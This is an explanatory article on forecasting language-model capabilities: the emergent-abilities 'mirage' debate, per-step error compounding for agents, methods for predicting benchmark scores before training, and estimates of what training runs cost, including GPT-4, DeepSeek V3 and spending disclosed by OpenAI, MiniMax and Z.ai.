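Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on GPT-3's arithmetic. They asked models of four sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same answers in two ways. As model size increased, exact-match accuracy jumped on answers of four or five digits, while performance measured by token edit distance improved smoothly. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest model scored slightly above chance, and that accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

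The four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, which leaves out the 13-billion-parameter version, where the 2022 list by Wei and colleagues put the threshold for three-digit addition. OpenAI's original 2020 results do include it, and they suggest that exact scoring accounts for only part of the jump. If each answer were three independent digits, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of the score, or about 20%, 21%, 44% and 93% for the models with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. That accuracy hardly changes between the first two models and then roughly doubles at 13 billion. The calculation is rough because some answers have four digits and a mistake in carrying can make more than one digit wrong.

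The second test surveyed the BIG-bench tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if the jumps came from the models, they should appear under every reasonable metric, but they found jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the jumps in a list that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, had labelled by hand. That share depends partly on how often BIG-bench used those two metrics, although it often scored a task in several ways.

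Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct check on Google's LaMDA models, whose answers were public. They took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grading, switched to the Brier score, and found that the jumps disappeared. They also warned that some jumps may be noise. By their count, BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families of models, so a jump could appear by chance in any of some 88,000 combinations.

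For the third test, the researchers created jumps in image-processing models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a harsh metric is enough to produce a jump, but not that harsh metrics produced the jumps reported in language models.

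The paper concludes only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that language models may still have real ones. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence, or AI as broadly capable as a person, that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The three tests don't support that claim, because they concern abilities that researchers already knew about and had a way to score.

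### Replies to the mirage argument

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that for many tasks people want the exact answer. A user who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a close answer like 37 doesn't help. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both measurements are correct, but the second matters more to anyone who has to get over the hurdle. Wei disputes the importance of the mirage argument, but not its mathematics. A company that sells a coding assistant, or a safety team worried about a dangerous ability, cares about when a model starts to complete whole tasks.

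Wei also pointed to tasks on which performance still jumps under smoother metrics. On one, which asks models to convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss curve bends sharply at a certain model size. On some other BIG-bench tasks, partial-credit scores rise steeply at the same point as exact-match scores. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, made the same objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also finds that continuous metrics smooth out only some of the jumps.

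Hindsight neglect is a better counterexample than any of these. Exact scoring can make an improvement look steeper, but it cannot turn one into a decline, because pⁿ rises whenever p does. The contest also scored this task by the models' loss on the correct answer, which is a smooth measure. The mirage argument depends on that loss falling smoothly with scale, but it did not, and larger models got worse at judging bets even as their loss on ordinary text kept falling.

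Even where a smooth curve exists, it may not have helped anyone predict a jump. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are still unpredictable because the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to tell which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could predict exact scores from smooth ones, and his own team had not managed it in 2022.

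OpenAI's HumanEval forecast is some evidence that jumps can be predicted, at least when small models solve every problem occasionally. Prediction is harder when small models never succeed, because the forecaster then has to estimate p, the accuracy per token, indirectly, and raising p to the power of the answer's length magnifies any error. For a ten-token answer, a forecast of 0.85 for p implies a 20% success rate. If the true value is 0.95, the model will succeed 60% of the time.

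Often the forecaster doesn't know what the steps are either. Addition can be done digit by digit, but few people could list everything a model has to get right to prove a new theorem or break into a computer system. *Emergent abilities and grokking* argues that people may be unable to break a complex task into predictable parts before they have solved it.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting scores on multiple-choice tests to the probability that models put on the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option 30% earns the point if three wrong options share the rest equally, but loses it if one of them has 40%. Predicting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one.

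### What the formula implies for agents

The same arithmetic applies to agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, such as searching files, editing a program and running it. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Success on a 50-step task | Task length at which success falls to about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 14 steps |
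| 2% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 61% | 69 steps |

The last two agents score 98% and 99% on single steps, but 36% and 61% on the 50-step task, and the better agent can handle tasks twice as long. A new generation can therefore seem barely better at short questions and yet be the first that is useful for long work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for continued spending on larger models, since the economic value of an agent may depend on how long a task it can finish. Completing 99% of 50-step tasks is much harder, because an agent could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

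Real agents can notice a mistake and fix it, which makes them more successful than the formula predicts. They can also get worse as they go. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. The best open model they tested, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first step but had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 steps. Models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones, and larger models had the same problem. Models that reasoned before answering did not, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

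For more realistic tasks, researchers have measured length by how long the work takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR, estimates each agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes 50% of the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work explained METR's results fairly well. This is pⁿ with minutes in place of tokens, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If the risk is constant, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. METR found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long.

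Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he reported that agents do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than a constant rate would imply, which suggested to him that their risk of failure falls as they work. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern without the risk falling during any task. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps in half its tasks and on 10% of steps in the other half. It will complete 63% of ten-step tasks. A constant rate fitted to that figure predicts about 10% success at 50 steps, but the agent will manage 31% because it still completes many of the easy tasks.

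Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, asking them for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In all four, the models were less accurate on the same opening steps when the task was longer, and the longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest single cause. A developer therefore can't predict an agent's accuracy on a fifty-step task by raising its per-step accuracy on short tasks to the fiftieth power.

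## 2024: First methods for predicting an ability before training

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score covered only problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally. In 2024, several research groups tried to make similar forecasts for tests on which small models do little better than guessing. Small models' accuracy on these tests shows no trend to extrapolate, so the groups looked for other measurements that improve before accuracy does and correlate with it later.

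### Llama 3's two-step forecast

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast a benchmark score for its largest Llama 3 model before training it. The benchmark was ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice school science test unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. The model has 405 billion parameters, and its pretraining took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 50 times as much as the largest Llama 2 model.

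The inputs were small pretraining runs of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. At each compute budget, the team trained models of several sizes and found the size that gave the lowest loss. It then measured these best-sized models' loss on the right answer, which can fall steadily while a model is still picking wrong options.

The team first fitted a straight line to this loss against the logarithm of training compute and extended it to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They then converted the predicted loss into a predicted accuracy by fitting a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near chance, rises steeply and flattens again near the top. The small runs covered only the low-accuracy end of the curve, so the team added the Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute.

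The forecast was only slightly too low. The first step extended the line to about 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run. The second step extrapolated less, because the best Llama 2 model had used about one-fiftieth of the target's compute. A developer without older, larger models would have had to guess the upper part of the curve. Meta was also somewhat fortunate that the Llama 2 models fitted the same curve despite their different training text and token list. ARC Challenge was a fairly easy target too, since even the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 83% on it after post-training. Meta reported no such forecast for a harder benchmark.

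### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Meta's procedure has to be redone for every benchmark. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary pretraining loss could predict performance on all of them. It might not, because that loss is averaged over text in which the answers to a particular test make up only a tiny part, if any.

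The team, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. It saved copies of each model throughout training and tested them on 12 benchmarks. It also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. When the researchers plotted scores against loss, models of all sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained on a lot of text scored about the same as a larger one trained on less if their losses were equal.

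On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The other 28 models, trained on at most a sixth as much text, stayed close to chance on these four, although some had four times as many parameters as the smallest of the three. Loss was therefore a better guide than size to which models had the ability.

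A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 9. An earlier study found breakthroughs on BIG-bench tasks at a perplexity of 8, but the two teams used different text and tokens, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

Du and colleagues also checked whether the scoring had caused the thresholds. They rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the right option and by the Brier score, and the thresholds stayed where they were. The Brier score adds up the squared error on each of the four options, so a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Brier scores improved before the loss reached 2.2, but they got no better than 0.75. The models were learning to spread their probability evenly over the options, which improves the score smoothly but doesn't require knowing any answers. On these two tests, at least, the mirage argument doesn't explain the jump.

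The team proposed to define an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. If the amount of training text is fixed, a scaling law then converts the threshold loss, η, into a model size:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, so the ability needs N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

L∞ is the irreducible loss, and N₀ and α are constants from the fit. Because α is small, a small error in the threshold η causes a large error in the predicted model size N. Suppose α is 0.2 and a forecaster thinks the threshold is 0.5 above the irreducible loss. If it is 0.4 above, the model has to be about three times as large as forecast.

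The bigger difficulty is that η, like the perplexity threshold from 2022, is unknown until some model has crossed it. Du and colleagues did not use their thresholds to forecast an unseen model, and they warned that larger models might not bring new thresholds. A threshold also applies only to models trained on the same text with the same token list, and developers usually change both between generations.

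Later tests qualified the result. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that performance improved predictably as loss fell on only 18 of 46 tasks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models that differ only in their random starting parameters can acquire the same ability at different points in training.

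### Finding the threshold by fine-tuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to locate a threshold before any model had crossed it. Fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models beat chance on it, and the more examples researchers use, the weaker a model can be. The Berkeley team therefore measured the threshold with various amounts of fine-tuning and extrapolated to almost none.

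They started from a series of saved copies of OpenLLaMA, an openly available model, in its version with 3 billion parameters. None of these copies could do the task from a prompt alone. The researchers fine-tuned each one on several subsets of the task's training examples, some with only a few hundred, and recorded the scores. They then fitted a line with an elbow in it:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

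L is the model's pretraining loss and B is roughly the score of a guesser. E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is how fast it rises after that. The position of the elbow depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fitted the constants k, α and C, along with A and B, to all the scores at once. They gave the smallest subsets the most weight because these come closest to no fine-tuning. For the forecast, they set D to the small number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt. E(D) is then the loss at which a model should begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

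The team tried this on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge) and CoLA, in which a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. The researchers could check their forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, which can do all four tasks from a prompt. Each predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss.

To see how early the method works, the researchers repeated the fit without the later copies of the small model. The table compares the training compute of the best model in the earliest successful fit with that of the first model that could do the task.

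| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These are the best cases. On GSM8K, one forecast failed narrowly even though a fit with less compute had succeeded.

The researchers also made a forecast that they could not check. APPS is a set of hard programming problems, and even the Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16% of them at the first attempt. After fine-tuning all three sizes of Llama 2, the team predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 lower than that model's. Llama 2's scaling law put this at about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model can't confirm or refute the forecast, because the company trained it on about eight times as much text, chosen differently.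 The same conversion from loss to model size applies to the earlier tests, where a forecast that misses by 0.1 in loss can be wrong about model size by a factor of nearly three.

Predicting an ability only fourfold ahead in compute is not enough to cover a generation like Llama 3, where compute rose nearly fiftyfold. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold lead with the thousandfold lead of OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which was easier to make. A fourfold lead is still enough for some decisions. The team correctly predicted which of two sets of training text would give a model above-chance MMLU scores sooner, without training the larger models that would show it.

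Nobody knows why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that more pretraining would have brought anyway, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. The method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills that no single set of examples covers. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) later forecast a GSM8K score a thousandfold ahead by giving small models hints from the solution instead of fine-tuning them.

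### Shared factors across public models

Few researchers outside the large companies can afford to train a series of models to fit a curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead collected the scores of 77 public models, already trained by others, on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that a developer trains by the same method at different sizes.

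Training compute is a poor way to compare models from different families, so the team replaced it with a few numbers calculated from the models' benchmark scores. It used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three of these sums, or factors, accounted for about 97% of the differences, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first factor is close to an average of all the benchmark scores. The second gives most weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within a family, the first factor rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

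To forecast a new task, the researchers fitted a sigmoid to the scores of weaker models:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + c)))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three factors, and the other constants come from the fit. The formula resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it uses three numbers for a model's capability instead of one.

The team fitted it to 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and tested it on 30 stronger ones. The tasks included word unscrambling and questions in Persian, both from the 2022 list of emergent abilities. The factors gave much more accurate forecasts than compute did. They also worked for three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, but the team had to lower the cutoff to a quarter of that value because too many of the weaker models could already do these tasks. With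 dozens of models on the chart, the supposed jumps looked like steep but smooth curves. This supports the suspicion that some jumps looked sudden only because earlier researchers had tested so few model sizes.

In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas and promised to check them against future models. By September, the forecasts had held up well on 20 newer models, including Meta's largest, which had used about 450 times the compute cutoff for the models used in fitting. The method also predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5, and these predictions relied heavily on programming ability. The evidence for agent tasks is more limited because the team held out only the top tenth of the models on each collection, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and GPT-4 alone on the other.

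The method directly predicts how a trained model will do on a difficult or expensive test from its results on cheap ones. Despite the 450-fold gap in compute, the formula can't by itself make a forecast before training, because it needs the new model's factors, which come from that model's benchmark scores. The team added a clarification about this to the paper in July 2024. A developer who wants a forecast before training must first estimate the new model's factors by extending the trend between compute and factors in its own model family, and any error in that estimate carries over into the forecast.

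*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) later found that only the first factor, not the second or third, clearly rises with compute. A rival method in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) made better predictions on 12 of 19 tasks.

### Why wrong answers make scores hard to predict

Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who had made the mirage argument in 2023, and six other researchers investigated why scores on such tests are hard to forecast when loss is easy to forecast. They followed the calculation from the model's probabilities to its score and measured how much of the link with compute remained after each step. They traced the problem to the incorrect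 answer options.

The calculation starts with the probability that a model gives to the right answer out of all the text it could produce. The scorer then divides this by the total probability of the listed options to get the right answer's share. The model earns a point if the right answer has the largest share.

Suppose the question is which planet is the largest, and the options are Jupiter, Saturn, Mars and Venus. Three imaginary models of increasing size might give these results:

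| Model | Jupiter | Saturn, Mars, Venus | Loss on "Jupiter" | Jupiter's share of the four | Brier score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 3.91 | 40% | 0.48 | 1 |
| Medium | 20% | 25%, 3%, 2% | 1.61 | 40% | 0.62 | 0 |
| Large | 60% | 20%, 5%, 5% | 0.51 | 67% | 0.17 | 1 |

On a four-option question whose right answer is Jupiter, the loss on that answer falls steadily from one model to the next, and a forecaster could extend that trend. But the medium model has also learned that Saturn is a plausible answer. Although Jupiter's probability is ten times what it was in the smaller model, its share of the total for the four options hasn't changed, and the medium model gets the question wrong. Its Brier score is also worse.

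Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this effect in five families of public models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's result. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they measured the log-likelihood of the right answer. It was that high for only 40% when they measured the right answer's share of the total probability the model gave the listed options, and for fewer still when they measured accuracy. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

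Switching to the Brier score didn't restore the link. This qualifies the group's earlier work, in which the Brier score had made jumps disappear. A smooth measure can remove a jump from a chart and still be hard to forecast, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options.

These effects don't necessarily cancel out over a long test. If a model gives the right option 40% probability on every four-option question, the wrong options average 20% each. The model gets a perfect score if the wrong options always split the remaining 60% evenly, but scores zero if one of them always gets all of it. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the probability is divided among the wrong options on each question.

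The researchers suggested fitting a separate trend to the probability of every wrong option. They saw some promise in this because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether such trends could be extended to larger models. The explanation also doesn't cover tasks such as writing a program, which have no list of wrong answers.

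Meta's forecast succeeded on ARC Challenge, the benchmark on which these correlations were so weak, probably because Meta predicted only the average score and based its curve on real models. The curve therefore already included the usual effect of the wrong options. Such a forecast works as long as wrong options take about as much probability from the right ones in the new model as in the earlier models, which Meta could not check until it had trained the new model.

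## 2024 and 2025: What a training run costs

Developers can't check a forecast like Meta's until they have paid for the run. They rarely publish the price, but outsiders can estimate it if they know roughly how much compute a model took and which chips the developer used. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

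Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice, often about a third, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the bracket gives the operations one chip does in an hour. Dividing the total number of operations by that figure gives the number of chip-hours.

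OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret, but in July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis released figures from its sources. Longport (2023) summarised them as about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP on some 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips over 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation it does about 3.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, so 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes some 53 million chip-hours. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the run costs about $80 million. The leaked figures are at least consistent with one another, since 25,000 chips running for 90 days make 54 million chip-hours.

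### Why estimates for GPT-4 differ

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated the cost of GPT-4's training compute at $78 million, based on cloud rental prices. SemiAnalysis's figure was $63 million, which implies a rental price of just over $1 per chip-hour. According to Meyer's *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of "more than" $100 million.

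The lowest estimate, $40 million, comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The team counted only electricity and the value that the hardware lost during the run. Chips lose value because newer ones do more for the same money, and the team assumed they lose about 28% a year. They estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy. By the time training started in 2022, A100s had been on sale for about two years and had lost more than 40% of their value. A three-month run reduced the remaining value by about 8%, or a little under $40 million, and electricity accounts for the rest of the estimate.

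| What the estimate counts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Value the hardware lost during the final run, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Rent for the chips during the final run | $63–80 million |
| Value the hardware lost during all of the model's development | $90 million |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million |

The choice of method matters even more for Google's Gemini Ultra, which cost $191 million at cloud prices but $30 million by Cottier and colleagues' method. Google makes its own chips, so it avoids the high markup on Nvidia's. Cottier and colleagues also assumed that the chips had lost more than half their value before the run began. A company that had to rent them would have paid closer to $191 million.

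### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues made such estimates for 45 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. They found that the cost of a final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.6-fold a year. The most expensive run in 2017 cost $600,000 and trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go.

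The growth rate is more reliable than the estimate for any one model, which could be wrong by a factor of three or four, or five for models trained on Google's chips. The team could compare its methods with a known cost in only a couple of cases. One was OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Its developers recorded a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the team's preferred method gave $0.7 million, so the preferred method may underestimate the cost for companies that rent their hardware.

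For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the researchers also estimated the cost of the whole development, including experiments and pay. Hardware made up 47–65% of that cost, research staff 29–49% and electricity 2–6%. The staff figures include company shares, which are hard to value. Gemini Ultra had the highest percentage for staff, but that may be an overestimate, because the researchers had to guess how much time each of its 941 listed contributors had spent on the model. Developers also have to find a site that can supply enough electricity. Gemini Ultra's chips needed about 35 megawatts, and the power required for the largest runs was doubling every year.

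Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Meyer that training compute was growing fourfold a year while hardware became about 1.3 times more efficient, so costs roughly tripled each year. Costs cannot grow at that rate for long. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, had calculated that the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than the output of the American economy by the mid-2030s.

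Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Costs have since grown somewhat more slowly than they assumed. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's estimates to track the most expensive run to date. As of July 2026, that run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, whereas growth of 2.4-fold a year would have made it about 18 times as much. Ten times GPT-4's $40 million is $400 million, and if the cost doubles every year from there, it will pass $1 billion towards the end of 2027.

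### Amodei's forecasts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected costs to rise much faster. In August 2023 he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might appear by 2025. In April 2024, The Decoder reported his estimate that current models cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two or three, and that those in training cost closer to $1 billion. He expected costs of $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* covers an interview a few months later in which he mentioned costs of $10 billion or even $100 billion by about 2027. In November, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he guessed that most leading companies were working at a scale of about $1 billion. He expected a few billion in 2025, perhaps more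 than $10 billion in 2026, and plans for $100 billion clusters by 2027.

These forecasts were too high for the cost of a final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent only about $500 million on the final runs of all the models it released in the year to March 2025, and Poleg's figures were still in the hundreds of millions in mid-2026. The forecasts are closer to what a company spends on developing all its models. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. By the first half of 2026, its expense for all its compute and infrastructure had reached $8.9 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported. The $100 billion figure for a cluster is the price of buying the hardware, which Cottier and colleagues found to be ten to a hundred times the cost of a single run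 on it.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and OpenAI's $5 billion

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model and said training it had cost $5.576 million. The figure became famous a month later, when the company released a reasoning model, R1, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. American companies were spending billions, so DeepSeek seemed to have matched them for a thousandth of the money.

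DeepSeek (2024) had multiplied the chip-hours of V3's final run by an assumed rent of $2:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek said its training cost figure excludes its earlier research and trial experiments. DatacenterDynamics pointed out that the figure is also not money DeepSeek paid to anyone, because the company did not rent the servers.

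For the final run alone, the number of chip-hours is believable. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek's H800 chips also have about three times the peak speed of an A100. Together these differences explain why V3's pretraining took about a twentieth of GPT-4's chip-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes a similar calculation, arrives at 2.5 million chip-hours, and concludes that V3 is consistent with the scaling laws.

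Meta's largest Llama 3 model is a closer comparison because it is nearly the same age. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives its training time as 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times V3's, although V3 performed as well or better. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and the two models learned from similar amounts of text. Nearly all of V3's advantage in chip-hours therefore came from using fewer parameters per token.

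OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 covered many models. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, the company spent $3 billion on training compute that year. It also counted $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it put research compute at $2 billion and the total for research and development at $5 billion. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on running its models for users.

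V3's $5.6 million should be compared with the cost of a single final run. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days and rented at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and a rent of $2, the run would have cost about $350 million. That is some 60 times as much as V3's, but GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, which is perhaps five or ten times as much as V3.

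Amodei argued that even this difference was normal. He estimated that better methods and hardware cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before V3, so an equally good model should have cost a third to a quarter as much. V3 was also worse than Sonnet, by a factor of two in compute on an estimate Amodei called generous, so a cost about one-eighth of Sonnet's would have fit the trend. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for American controls on chip exports to China, and he did not give Sonnet's exact cost, so outsiders can't check the ratio. But his main point doesn't depend on it. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion, and V3's pretraining used only 2,048 chips for less than two months.

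Amodei thinks companies spend at least as much on training when costs fall, because better models are so valuable. If a new method halves the cost of training a given model, a company will use it to train a better one for the original price.

### How small a share final runs take

For some time, OpenAI's 2024 accounts were the only basis for estimating how a developer divides its research compute. In January 2026 two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to disclose their spending on research compute. Denain and Wu used the formula to calculate the cost of the companies' final runs and compared it with those totals.

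| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Companies pay for a model's development months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with models released in the 12-month period that began one quarter later. They did not know the companies' utilisation or chip prices, so they assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and a utilisation of roughly 15–35% for pretraining, with lower values for reinforcement learning. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from around these ranges to see how much the result varied.

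The margins of error are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low because Denain and Wu excluded Hailuo from the final runs but could not exclude Hailuo research from the total. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending leaves out hardware it owns. OpenAI's share depends on documents from September 2024 that include projections for the rest of the year, and on Epoch AI's guess about research compute. If research compute cost only $1 billion, the share rises to about 12%. Even with these corrections, final runs would make up less than half of each company's spending.

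The share of actual operations is probably higher than the share of spending, because chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers look for a bug, and the company still pays for them.

Cottier and colleagues had estimated that a model's total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, with a middle value of 2.2, whereas OpenAI's 9.6% implies a factor of about ten. Their estimate covered the work on one model and relied on examples such as OPT-175B, whose developers put the total at about twice the largest run, while Denain and Wu counted everything a company spent on research, including projects that never led to a release.

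### What the rest buys

Most of the remaining compute goes to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data (training text that models write), basic research and models that the company never releases. Some of the unreleased models are larger ones that turned out badly and needed another attempt.

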